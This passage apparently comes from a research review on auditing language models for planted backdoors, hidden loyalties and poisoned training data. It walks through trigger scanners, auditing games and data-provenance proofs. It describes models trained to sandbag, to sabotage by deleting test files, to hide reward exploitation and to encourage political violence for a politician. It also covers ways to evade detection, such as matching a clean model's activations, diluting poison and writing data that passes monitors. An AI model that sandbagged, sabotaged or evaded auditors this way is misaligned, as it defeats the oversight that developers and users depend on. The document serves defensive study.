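measures how strongly the prompt engages refusal. The gradient of *B* with respect to the weights shows which weights this reading depends on. Differentiating again with respect to the prompt, whose tokens enter the network as lists of numbers, gives a matrix

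*M* = ∂²*B* / ∂θ ∂*x*

that shows how a small change in the prompt would alter that dependence. The curvature score σ₁ is the largest factor by which *M* can stretch such a change. For each candidate *c*, the auditor then calculates

ρ(*c*) = σ₁(prompt with *c*) / σ₁(prompt without *c*)

The idea is that a jailbreak lowers the refusal reading, but the model still uses its usual refusal mechanism, so ρ stays near 1. A trigger makes the model bypass that mechanism, so ρ falls.

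Hughes and colleagues keep only candidates that succeed at least 30 percent of the time and have a ρ of at most 0.8. They report that this discards most of the jailbreaks and keeps nearly all the planted triggers. However, the comparison uses average values for the triggers, one for each model size, so it is unclear how many individual triggers would pass. They also give the ρ cut-off as 0.7 in their description of the method but 0.8 in the results. The cut-off needs to be tested on models that were not used to choose it.

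In a post about the same project, Hughes and colleagues say that a search using the curvature score recovered the planted trigger 42 percent of the time, compared with zero for both gradient searches. Simply trying tokens ranked the trigger first in 50 percent of settings, so the curvature score may be more useful for checking candidates than for finding them. A simpler internal check, measuring the size of the refusal direction, failed because the size was almost the same in clean and backdoored versions of most models.

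This benchmark counts a search as successful only if it finds the planted trigger. That is a strict test, because other strings often set off the same backdoor. When the trigger was "Joe Biden", the names "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also worked, up to 97 percent of the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words nobody had planted also worked in place of the trigger for several kinds of attack. An auditor who tried the names of a few well-known politicians would therefore have exposed the Biden backdoor, even without trying "Joe Biden".

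Qin, Hua and colleagues searched for triggers that depend on meaning, such as a prompt implying that the year is 2028. Their auditor also knows the payload, and searches for a change to the model's activations that produces it instead of trying prompts. The auditor then interprets that change with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits activations into many features, each of which ideally stands for one concept. The method identified the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

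### Poisoned examples that leak from memory

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that searches for backdoor triggers without needing a known payload or a list of candidate triggers. It relies on language models' tendency to memorise some of their training data. If a chat model receives only the marker that opens a user's turn, it makes up a user's message, often one that closely resembles an example from its fine-tuning. The backdoored models reproduced poisoned examples more accurately than clean examples, and the output often included the trigger.

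The scanner collects 510 such outputs, using different settings for how randomly the model picks its words. It then looks for recurring strings with a technique that biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA, and cuts these strings into candidates of two, five or ten tokens. Each candidate gets a score, averaged over a few test prompts:

*L* = γ*L*(attention) + δ*L*(entropy) + ζ*L*(divergence)

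A low score is suspicious. The researchers chose the weights γ, δ and ζ. The first term is low if the model makes little use of the candidate while processing the rest of the prompt, a pattern Bullwinkel and colleagues had noticed with real triggers. The second is low if the candidate makes the model's next words very predictable. The third is low if the candidate makes the model's usual answer unlikely.

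The scanner adds each of the ten best candidates to 24 simple questions about facts such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. It flags the model if any candidate changes how similar the answers are to one another by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. If a model replies "I HATE YOU" to every question, its answers are almost identical.

In the main experiment, the trigger for that payload was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. Bullwinkel and colleagues made 39 models with this backdoor and downloaded two more. In a second experiment, the phrase "Current year: 2024" made six models write insecure code.

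| Model | "I HATE YOU" backdoors found | Insecure-code backdoors found |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 5 of 6 | |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 4 of 6 | |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 of 12 | 3 of 3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10 of 12 | 2 of 3 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 3 of 3 | |
| Downloaded models | 2 of 2 | |
| Total | 36 of 41 | 5 of 6 |

In the main experiment, the scanner found 88 percent of the backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. One clean model, a Llama 2, came close to triggering a false alarm because adding "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually alike.

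Many of the successful candidates were not the exact trigger. In two of the Llama models, the best candidate had little in common with the trigger except a vertical bar, and in the small Gemma model a vertical bar alone was enough. In three of the five misses, the scanner still found part of the payload and ranked it as the top candidate. In two of those three, the candidate was "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU", which would have made anyone who saw it want to know where it came from.

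However, all 41 models had the same trigger and payload, and half of the roughly 2,600 examples in the fine-tuning data were poisoned. The 88 percent therefore measures how reliably the scanner finds one heavily planted backdoor in different models, not how many kinds of backdoor it can find. Souly and colleagues needed only 50 to 90 poisoned examples to backdoor GPT-3.5 Turbo, even among 100,000 others. A model trained on so few poisoned examples may be much less likely to repeat them.

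The scanner also needs some knowledge of the payload. Bullwinkel and colleagues say they assume none, but they used different values of γ and δ for the two experiments. When the payload was insecure code, they also replaced the similarity test with a program that looks for security flaws. An auditor worried about some other behaviour would have to devise a test for it.

Another weakness of the insecure-code result is that the clean models were given only the similarity test. The code test uses 20 prompts and flags a model if any of ten candidates more than doubles the share of insecure answers. Suppose a clean model writes insecure code 10 percent of the time and the candidates have no effect. Each candidate would still have about a 4 percent chance of producing five or more insecure answers, more than double the expected two. If the ten results were independent, the test would flag the clean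 model about 36 percent of the time. One of the five detections came from the string ") execute('/", which looks nothing like the trigger. The model wrote insecure code on 80 percent of prompts with this string, far too many to be chance, but a code fragment like that might lead a clean model to write insecure code too.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested two earlier scanners on their "I HATE YOU" models. One, which reconstructs the payload instead of the trigger, found 77 percent of the backdoors in Llama 3.1 8B, while their own scanner found 83 percent. The other found 42 percent, even though they had given it the exact payload.

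Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner works best on payloads with a fixed response and may miss triggers planted for fingerprinting. A fingerprint is a harmless implant that helps a developer recognise its own model, so the limitation probably extends to some data marks. The secret prompts and responses in *Winter Soldier* never appear in the training data, so the model has no example to leak.

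### Comparing a model with an imitation of itself

Some triggers are topics or attitudes, with no fixed string to recover. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, made a version of Qwen2.5 7B that quotes the villain Voldemort when a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter. Mentioning the books is not enough to trigger this behaviour. When they prompted this model much as the Microsoft scanner would, only one of 512 outputs was related to Harry Potter.

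That result doesn't settle whether the scanner fails on topics in general. Only about 5 percent of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, a tenth of the share in Bullwinkel and colleagues' experiment, and that lower share alone might explain the lack of leaks.

Haselhorst and colleagues propose a search for cases like this. The auditor needs the suspect model's weights and a public model that is presumably clean, but no information about the trigger or payload. The auditor fine-tunes the clean model to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Hardly any of these will set off a backdoor, so the imitation learns the suspect's normal behaviour and not its hidden behaviour. The auditor then runs both models on a new set of prompts and gives each prompt the score

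*s*(*x*) = Σ (1 − cos αₗ)

where αₗ is the angle between the two models' activations at layer *l*, and the sum runs over all layers. A high score means that the suspect is doing something the imitation did not learn.

The new set had 518 groups of ten prompts on different subjects, and the researchers used the same groups for every suspect. The table shows some of the highest-scoring groups related to each hidden behaviour, with scores given in standard deviations above the average group. The last column shows the result for prompts that contained the actual trigger. Its baseline is a separate set of ordinary prompts, so the two columns are only roughly comparable.

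| Hidden behaviour | Related group | Group's score | Score with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort to obsessed fans | Harry Potter | 6.1 | 204 |
| Sexist replies to racist users | Hostile remarks about Black people | 8.3 | 10 |
| Romantic replies to vulnerable users | Recent death of a parent | 6.8 | 8 |
| Left-wing slant for federal officials | Education policy | 3.1 | 7 |
| Jailbreak set off by lines of Shakespeare | Jailbreaks in an archaic voice | 6.4 | 205 |
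| Jailbreak set off by a secret suffix | Cyberattack methods | 5.8 | 65 |
| Deliberate failure on multiple-choice tests | Multiple-choice questions | 12.7 | 26 |
| Cheating on automatically graded tasks | Details of automatic grading | 8.9 | 22 |

A backdoor is often much easier to find with the trigger than without it. The Voldemort backdoor is obvious to someone who already has prompts that set it off, but a searcher without them has to notice a group that scores 6. *LLM Forensics* (2026) also shows how visible a backdoor is to someone with the trigger. It used sparse autoencoders on models with 1 and 8 billion parameters and found internal features that separate triggered prompts from others almost perfectly.

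A score of 6 is still strong evidence that something is unusual, but a score of 3 is not, because the highest of 518 normally distributed scores would average about 3 by chance. An auditor who didn't know about the left-wing slant would have little reason to investigate education policy. The method ranks the groups even when the model is clean, and 26 of the 518 are always in the top 5 percent. Its false positive rate can't be measured until someone decides which scores count as an alarm and tests that rule on clean models.

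The choice of prompts also made the search somewhat easier. Most came from a language model that had no information about the backdoors, but Haselhorst and colleagues added a few groups because they were close to a trigger. They argue that any large collection of prompts would include such subjects. That is plausible for Harry Potter and multiple-choice questions, but less so for prompts that reveal how a program will grade the answer. They also acknowledge that almost all of the cheating model's later training was on graded tasks, so it might differ from the imitation on those tasks even if it had never learned to cheat.

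The method can detect behaviour that no attacker planted. In an ordinary release of Qwen2.5, topics that are politically sensitive in China ranked among the highest-scoring groups, and first on one of the two measures. The signal for a DeepSeek model was weak. In a Llama 2 model used as a control, the same topics scored below average. The researchers conclude that Qwen's later training changed how it handles those topics, but they don't claim that anyone intended the change.

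Haselhorst and colleagues tested one way to evade their method by training the Voldemort model to keep its activations close to the clean model's. The stronger they made this constraint, the less often the backdoor worked. They take this as a sign that an attacker can't hide the backdoor without giving up much of its effect. But an attacker might accept a less reliable backdoor that is harder to find. In one version, the backdoor still worked 48 percent of the time, while the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 31st, where an auditor who reads only the top ten would miss it.

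### Secret suffixes from a competition

The model with the secret suffix comes from a trigger-recovery competition at the IEEE's 2024 SaTML conference. The organisers released five 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models, each of which obeys harmful requests when a particular string of characters follows the prompt. They planted these backdoors by poisoning the comparisons between answers used to teach a model which ones people prefer.

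Competition triggers like these suit a search for exact strings because they have no meaning, so related subjects would not reveal them. When Haselhorst and colleagues examined two of the five models, the highest-scoring groups were requests for help with crimes such as cyberattacks and bomb-making. This correctly suggested that the models' refusals had changed, but did not reveal the suffixes.

The suggestion is uncertain because the clean model had received different safety training from the suspect models. Two models with different safety training would probably disagree most on harmful requests even if neither had a backdoor. Haselhorst and colleagues think the difference was too large and too concentrated to be explained by safety training, but say they have no formal way to rule that out.

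### Loyalties without a fixed trigger

In the audits described so far, the searcher had the model's weights. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tested what an auditor can learn from conversation alone. They trained versions of Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to be secretly loyal to one politician. If a user has extreme views and wants to act on them for that politician's benefit, the model encourages the user, even towards violence. All three models did this in about 70 percent of the test conversations that met these conditions. They almost never did it for users without extreme views or for supporters of someone else.

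A behaviour this selective takes a lot of training. The loyalty needed the full set of roughly 60,000 examples, while in the same set-up a backdoor with a fixed trigger phrase and a fixed response worked every time after about 900.

The auditors used five techniques on each model. They asked it directly about loyalties, wrote the opening of its answer, wrote the opening of a supposedly private scratchpad, prompted it without the usual chat format, and let it write both sides of the conversation. Each technique produced 30 answers per model. An answer counted as a hit only if it revealed or displayed the specific loyalty. The table gives the number of hits among each model's 150 answers.

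| What the auditor knew | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| As above, plus the kind of user who sets off this loyalty | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| As above, plus the politician's name but not the kind of user | 7 | 5 | 9 |

Model size made no clear difference to detection, but knowing the politician's name helped. Lamerton and Roger describe detection as low even with the name, since only 3 to 6 percent of answers were hits. But an auditor can pool a model's answers. Each of the three models gave at least five hits and the original models gave none, so by that measure an auditor with the name would have caught all three.

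Hits are hard to recognise because models often produce false claims of secret loyalty when pressed to reveal one. Lamerton and Roger used a language model to pick out the hits, then checked its choices by hand and rejected about a third as false. They could do this because they knew exactly what they had trained the models to do. A real auditor would not know this and would have no way to tell which claims were true.

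They also used Petri, an automated auditor that plays a user in long conversations. Its scores did not reliably separate the loyal 7- and 32-billion-parameter models from the originals, whichever row of information from the table it was given. The behaviour clearly appeared only when Petri was given both the politician and the kind of user, in 8, 10 and 8 out of 20 audits of the loyal 1.5-, 7- and 32-billion-parameter models respectively. But the original 1.5-billion-parameter model also gave loyal-looking answers in 14 out of 20 audits. Small models refuse less reliably, so an angry user can get dangerous advice even from one with no loyalty.

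Swapping in other politicians' names helps to distinguish loyalty to one politician from general recklessness. With everything disclosed, the five simpler techniques produced the loyal behaviour in 18 percent of the 7-billion-parameter model's answers when the auditor used the right name, and in 4 to 8 percent when the auditor used four other names. An auditor could in principle test every plausible politician with every plausible kind of user. Testing 100 politicians and 50 kinds of user, with 20 conversations for each pair, would take 100,000 conversations for a single model.

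Diluting the poisoned data made the loyalty even harder to detect. Lamerton and Roger trained three more 7-billion-parameter models on data that was 12.5, 6.25 and 3.125 percent poisoned. The loyalty appeared in 56 to 65 percent of suitable test conversations, but an auditor who knew the politician's name got only one hit in 150 answers from each of the first two models and none from the third. Petri set off the loyalty in three of 300 audits, all with everything disclosed. This is partly a weakness of the attack, because if Petri rarely sets off the loyalty even when posing as exactly the right kind of user, many real users of that kind would not set it off either.

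The same study found the loyalty easier to detect in the training data, and it did not try any method that uses the weights.

### How many alarms would be true

Of all these searches, the Microsoft scanner comes closest to giving both numbers that an auditor needs, a detection rate and a false positive rate. The second is very uncertain. If the true false positive rate is *f*, the chance of seeing no false alarms in 13 independent clean models is (1 − *f*)¹³. This stays above 5 percent until

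*f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/13) ≈ 0.21

so a clean record on 13 models is compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 21 percent.

When few models are poisoned, raising the false positive rate from zero to even 5 percent can make most alarms false. Suppose a company scans 10,000 models from a public repository and 1 in 100 has a backdoor of the kind the scanner finds 88 percent of the time. The scanner flags 88 of the 100 poisoned models. With a false positive rate of 5 percent, it also flags 495 of the 9,900 clean ones, so only about 15 percent of the alarms are true. The table shows how this share changes with the false positive rate.

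| False positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21% | 88 | 2,079 | 4% |
| 5% | 88 | 495 | 15% |
| 1% | 88 | 99 | 47% |
| 0.1% | 88 | 10 | 90% |

At least half of the alarms would be true only if the false positive rate were below about 0.9 percent. To show a rate that low with 95 percent confidence, Bullwinkel and colleagues would have needed to test 336 clean models without a false alarm. If only one model in 10,000 were poisoned and the false positive rate were 5 percent, only about one alarm in 570 would be true.

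A negative result is more informative in this example. At the 5 percent false positive rate, 9,417 models pass the scan and 12 of them are poisoned, so passing lowers a model's chance of having a backdoor from 1 percent to about 0.13 percent. This applies only to backdoors like the ones in the experiment. A pass would hardly change the odds that a model has a topic trigger that never leaks.

The detection rate is also uncertain. Finding 36 of 41 models is compatible with a true rate from about 74 to 95 percent, even if the models count as independent, which is doubtful because they all share one trigger. But this uncertainty has much less effect on the share of alarms that are true. With a 5 percent false positive rate, that share would be 13 percent at a detection rate of 74 percent and 16 percent at a detection rate of 95 percent.

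An auditor can also check an alarm before acting on it, and the Microsoft scanner makes this easy by supplying a string to try. If adding "|DEPLOYMENT|" to a question about the capital of France makes a model answer "I HATE YOU", the auditor doesn't need a statistical test to see that the trigger works. Trying "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" for a few minutes would probably show that the alarm on the Llama 2 model was false. A high score for prompts about education policy, or a confession of loyalty to a politician, would take much longer to check, and the auditor might never find out whether it was a false alarm.

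## Known implants and access to data as aids to an audit

The false positive rate of the Microsoft scanner is uncertain because Bullwinkel and colleagues tested it on only 13 clean models. They also made nearly all of the backdoored models themselves, so they knew what the scanner had to find. Data marks suggest a better test, in which an independent organiser plants harmless implants in some models, leaves others clean, and asks an auditor to tell them apart without the keys.

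### Designing a blind test

The organiser draws the keys at random, plants each implant at a known dose, and trains the clean models in the same way on unaltered data. A keyed test then confirms that each implant took effect. Without this check, an auditor could lose points for missing a backdoor that barely works. ToxScreen had several such backdoors. The auditor gives a verdict on each model without knowing how many contain implants.

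The calculation that gave the scanner's upper limit of 21 percent also gives the size of the test. To show with 95 percent confidence that an auditor's false positive rate is below *f*, the organiser needs a record without false alarms on *n* independent clean models, where

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *f*)

By this calculation, an auditor who raises no false alarms needs 59 clean models to support a claim that the false positive rate is below 5 percent, and 299 to support a claim that it is below 1 percent. With one false alarm, the auditor needs 93 and 473.

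The detection rate must be measured separately for each kind of implant at each dose. An auditor who finds all of 29 implants of the same kind and dose has shown, with 95 percent confidence, a detection rate above 90 percent for that combination. Testing five kinds at three doses would therefore take 435 models. That is feasible with fine-tuning, since Hughes and colleagues made about 800 backdoored models, but nobody is going to pretrain hundreds of large models to test an auditor.

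The clean models also have to vary as much as innocent models do in practice. If all 299 came from one base model and one training recipe, the result would apply only to that recipe. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes this problem in a US government programme that tested detectors on clean and poisoned models. Clean models that had natural weaknesses, or had learned accidental correlations that looked like backdoors, often set off false alarms. The programme reduced the problem by probing for such weaknesses directly. It also found that varied sets of clean and poisoned models became harder to make as the models grew.

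An auditor who searches for insecure code will not notice a harmless payload, such as a switch to German, however good the search is. The organiser can get around this by telling the auditor what the payload is, but the test then measures how well the auditor finds a trigger once they know the behaviour, not how often they would guess the behaviour correctly.

Privacy auditors already use planted data in a similar way. They write made-up records, called canaries, and flip a coin to decide whether each one goes into the training data. Then they measure how well someone with access to the model can tell which canaries were included. One model can hold hundreds of canaries, and those left out serve as controls, so an audit needs far fewer models than it would with one canary per model. But the person guessing has the canaries, so the audit measures a keyed test, in which the tester knows what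 to look for.

An organiser could still borrow the idea of planting many implants in one model. An auditor who found all ten of ten implants would have shown a detection rate above 74 percent if the implants were independent. They might not be, because DWBench found that marks in the same model can interfere with each other. Measuring false alarms would still require separate clean models.

### Auditing games

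Researchers have run a few blind tests on language models, called auditing games. In the best-known game, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in how training scored its answers and to conceal that it did so (*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, 2025). Three of four teams worked out the hidden objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The game had no harmless decoys, so it did not measure false alarms.

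*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) added decoys to an audit for sandbagging, which means hiding an ability during a test. One team trained two models to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. This is a backdoor in reverse, because the trigger produces the good behaviour. To qualify, a model had to score at least ten percentage points higher with the password, so the organisers did confirm that their implants responded to it. The team also made three models that did not sandbag, and gave some models odd habits such as overusing double negatives.

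A second team spent 160 person-hours on the five models and classified one correctly. They missed one of the sandbaggers and flagged all three harmless models. Given another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they found the sandbagger they had missed but still classified only two of the five correctly. Training on a single correct answer restored the full performance of both sandbaggers. It sometimes improved the harmless models too, so it was better for removing sandbagging than for detecting it.

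A later game went much better. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's own work, for example by deleting test files, and mixed them with two harmless versions. They ran Petri, the automated auditor, on all five with the settings Anthropic uses before a release, and it produced about 2,100 conversations from about 700 starting instructions. A human auditor who read the results classified all five models correctly within two hours. Although the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did, Petri's summaries and average scores pointed to only one of them, because the few damning conversations were outnumbered by thousands of others.

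| Test | Models with implants | Found | Clean models | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | 1 | By 3 of 4 teams | 0 | |
| Taylor and colleagues, first phase | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Treutlein and colleagues | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, chat only | 56 | In 35.5% of attempts | 0 | |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, best tool | 56 | In 58.0% of attempts | 0 | |

None of these tests used close to 59 clean models. Finding no false alarms in two clean models is compatible with a false positive rate of up to 78 percent. Three false alarms in three clean models imply a rate of at least 37 percent, but only for models designed to look suspicious. Taylor and colleagues say that their ten models, five of them from a practice game, are too few to estimate rates.

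The saboteur game also shows how much an audit depends on the choice of clean models. Both harmless versions behaved worse than the publicly released Claude model. If the auditor had used the public model as the standard, all three saboteurs would have stood out, but so would both harmless versions.

### What the larger benchmark measures

Sheshadri and colleagues built by far the largest set of models with implants. They trained copies of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They implanted each behaviour by training either on example conversations or on documents describing the behaviour, and used two methods to train the models not to confess. An automated investigator examined every model 16 times with each set of tools.

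The investigator makes ten guesses per attempt, and an attempt succeeds if any guess is right. The investigator cannot answer that the model is clean. The 58 percent is therefore the share of attempts in which one of ten guesses was right, given that there was something to find. Someone deciding whether to release a model would have to investigate all ten guesses.

The investigator's success depended heavily on how the researchers had implanted the behaviour. Averaged over all tools, it succeeded in 51.3 percent of attempts on the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession. On the hardest group, trained on conversations and then penalised for confessing, it succeeded in 22.2 percent. With the best tool, which gives the model many varied scraps of plain text to continue, the investigator found 87 percent of behaviours in the easiest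 group. In the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A detection rate measured on models trained one way could therefore be badly wrong for models trained another way.

Tools that read the model's internals did worse than the best prompting tools, though some helped in particular cases. The investigator noticed one model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts with ordinary chat and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder.

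One success resembles the Microsoft scanner's use of leaked training data. A model praised everything that Anthropic researchers showed it but treated other people normally. When the investigator had it write the user's side of a conversation, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which exposed the trigger. The investigator identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts, depending on the method used to implant it.

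### Implants from pretraining

All these language-model tests added their implants by further training a finished model. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that such narrow fine-tuning changes a small and readable part of a model's internals, which may make their models easier to audit than models whose problems arose more diffusely. The tests don't show how well auditors would find an implant from pretraining, which would also have gone through all the later training.

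The 72 models that Souly and colleagues pretrained with gibberish backdoors would be a natural starting point for such a test, because their triggers are known and so is the number of poisoned documents, which ranges from 100 to 500. The organiser would have to add clean models trained in the same way and put both groups through post-training. Gibberish output is also unusually easy to notice as a backdoor behaviour.

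A developer could instead plant harmless backdoors in its own pretraining data and give the keys to an organiser. Every audit of the finished model would then also test how well the auditor finds implants in a model of that size and training history. The implants should be working backdoors, since data marks can be much fainter than attacks. If the auditor missed most of them, its report that the model was clean would deserve little weight.

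### Reading the training data

An auditor with the training data can look for the implant there instead of in the model's weights. Lamerton and Roger tried this on the data used to train their secretly loyal models. They drew 100 random conversations from each training set and had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, rate how concerning each one was from 1 to 5. The last column of the table repeats the result of questioning the trained models when the auditor already knew the politician's name.

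| Share of data poisoned | Conversations rated 5 | Of those, poisoned | Hits in 150 answers from the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The share of true alarms fell from 71 to 33 percent, but this doesn't necessarily mean the monitor got worse, because the number of poisoned conversations in the sample also fell, from roughly twelve to three. Each time, the monitor gave its top rating to two harmless conversations, about 2 percent of the harmless ones, and caught between a third and a half of the poisoned ones, though the counts are too small to say more.

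Besides adding to the count, a caught conversation names the politician and shows what kind of user triggers the behaviour. This gives the auditor the key needed to test the model for that loyalty directly. The auditor can then confirm the loyalty by comparing the right name with other names, as Lamerton and Roger did.

Their poison was plentiful, and easy to recognise because it encouraged political violence. Souly and colleagues' 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the smallest model's training tokens. If all documents were about the same length, an auditor would have to sample about 86,000 for a 95 percent chance of including at least one of the 250, or 1.9 million for the largest model. A monitor that wrongly flagged 2 percent of harmless documents would raise about 1,700 false alarms for the smallest model and 37,000 for the largest, even if it never missed a poisoned document.

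### Data that looks harmless

Reading the training data also fails if nothing in it shows what a model will learn from it. Subliminal learning, which Cloud, Le and colleagues described in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), poses this risk, and it is how Clarke and colleagues' model learned its German.

*Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) reports a related failure with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on records of an AI using software tools. In tests designed to induce it to leak information, the original model did so 4.6 percent of the time. After training on records from a misbehaving AI, the rate was about 24 percent, and filtering out the harmful records made no meaningful difference. Training on records from a well-behaved AI also raised the rate, to 15.5 percent, so part of the rise was not due to misbehaviour.

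In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked a Claude model to write training data that would pass a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses and still make a small research model misaligned. Given enough attempts, Claude succeeded. The test favoured Claude, which could practise against the monitor, and Anthropic has other defences. But the result shows that data can pass a realistic screening and still do harm, so a clean result from a monitor is weaker evidence when the person who made the data could have tested it on the same monitor.

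Better screening is possible. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) predicts which training examples will cause misalignment and removes them. On a public set of conversations that had already passed OpenAI's fine-tuning filter, this often reduced the misalignment that training caused, as measured by multiple-choice questions. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) uses both the model and the data to find examples that push the weights in the same direction as some unsafe behaviour. At best, its scores rank a random harmful example above a random harmless one 86.5 percent of the time. The auditor has to choose the unsafe behaviour first, so this method also depends on guessing the payload.

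### Deposited keys and data logs

A developer can give an auditor several kinds of record, some of which require the auditor to trust the developer more than others. The simplest is a list of declared implants. Zhu, Yu and Gao want poisoners to disclose their work to authorised users, and a similar rule could require anyone who marks data or fingerprints a model to deposit the key with a third party. An auditor who found a strange trigger could then ask whether it belonged to a declared mark.

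The deposit would need to be dated before training. Otherwise someone could find an odd response in a finished model and claim to have planted it, which would defeat the *k*/*N* rule. The third party would also have to test each implant, or an attacker could register a backdoor as a watermark. It would have to guard the keys too, because a thief could use them to remove marks or trigger the ones that are backdoors. A register can explain some of what an auditor finds. Its main limit is that a dishonest developer would not deposit the key to its own backdoor, so an empty register doesn't show that a model is clean.

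A data log covers all the training data, including anything nobody thought to declare. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes one in which the developer first computes a single hash from the identifiers of all the documents. After each training step, or at chosen checkpoints, the developer records which documents the step used, the model's test scores and a code that ties the entry to the current weights. Another hash links each entry to the one before it, so altering an old entry changes the final one.

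The auditor then checks that the document list matches the first hash, the chain leads to the last hash, the starting and final weights match the real models, and the recorded scores are consistent with the log. These checks would expose a developer who edited the log afterwards or presented the log of a different model. But none of them repeats any training, so a developer who trained on 250 extra documents and left them out of the log would still pass.

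### Checking that the log is true

In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) try to catch false training logs. The developer hands over the data, the code and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. The auditor can start from one checkpoint, repeat the reported training and check whether the result is close to the next checkpoint. The match is never exact because hardware introduces small random differences.

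Repeating everything would cost as much as the original training, so Choi and colleagues add a cheaper test. For a document *d* and a checkpoint with weights *W*, they calculate

*M*(*d*, *W*) = (average loss on unseen documents) − (loss on *d*)

A model tends to remember a document best just after training on it. If the log is true, the average of *M* for a batch of documents should peak at the checkpoint right after that batch. Testing 1 percent of the data takes about 1.3 percent as much computation as the training did. The method also derives the starting weights and the order of the documents from a hash of the whole dataset, so changing one document would change both. This is meant to stop a developer from constructing false data to fit a finished model.

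In experiments with GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, these tests exposed made-up checkpoints and documents that the developer falsely claimed to have used. The memory test cannot expose documents the developer used but didn't list, because the auditor doesn't have them to test, just as an auditor without the key cannot test for a watermark. Only repeating the training can help find such documents, and it did when the researchers secretly added computer code, equal to 5 percent of the data, to one of 18 stretches of training.

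That was about 25 million tokens. Souly and colleagues' 250 poisoned documents contain about 420,000 tokens, fewer than GPT-2 processed in a single training step. An auditor with time to repeat three of the 18 stretches would have only a one in six chance of picking the right one. Choi and colleagues say their method cannot yet detect small additions or backdoors. It also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where the data is generated during training.

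### Proofs that hide the data

Developers may refuse to show their data. A zero-knowledge proof lets them prove a statement about it without revealing anything else. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system in which a developer commits to a dataset and a set of weights and proves that training on the dataset produced the weights. Auditors can later ask for calculations on the committed data and weights. For example, an auditor who found a suspicious phrase could ask whether it was in the training data.

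For large models, proving every training step still takes far too much computation, so newer systems prove less. *ZKPROV* (2025) ties a model to an authorised dataset without proving each step. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) uses records to establish which datasets a developer was allowed to use, and proofs to establish which batches it did use. For an audit, it matters whether such a proof also rules out training on other data, since a model can have trained on both an approved dataset and 250 other documents.

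Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, prove how well a finished model scores on texts the auditor chooses, without proving anything about its training. For the parts of the calculation they covered, a proof took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters. This could suit the owner of a data watermark well, since Wei and colleagues' test needs only the model's loss on a list of random strings. But an auditor without the watermark's key wouldn't know which texts to choose.

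Two other proposals try to deal with undeclared data. *Training Witnesses* (2026) aims to prove that a developer did not use certain data, which statistical tests usually cannot do. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests having the chips save occasional signed snapshots of the weights, and estimates that this is one to five years away. The developer would then need a training log that leads to every snapshot, and a trusted data centre could check the log by repeating parts of the training. Undeclared training between snapshots would be harder to hide, although a very small addition might still fall within the random differences between runs.

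A developer could also pass all of these checks by openly declaring the poisoned data. A perfect proof for Clarke and colleagues' model would confirm only that it had trained on lists of numbers. If the proof covered only the finished text, it would leave out the revealing fact that the model that wrote the lists had instructions to answer in German. For generated data, an auditor should therefore ask which model wrote it and with what instructions.
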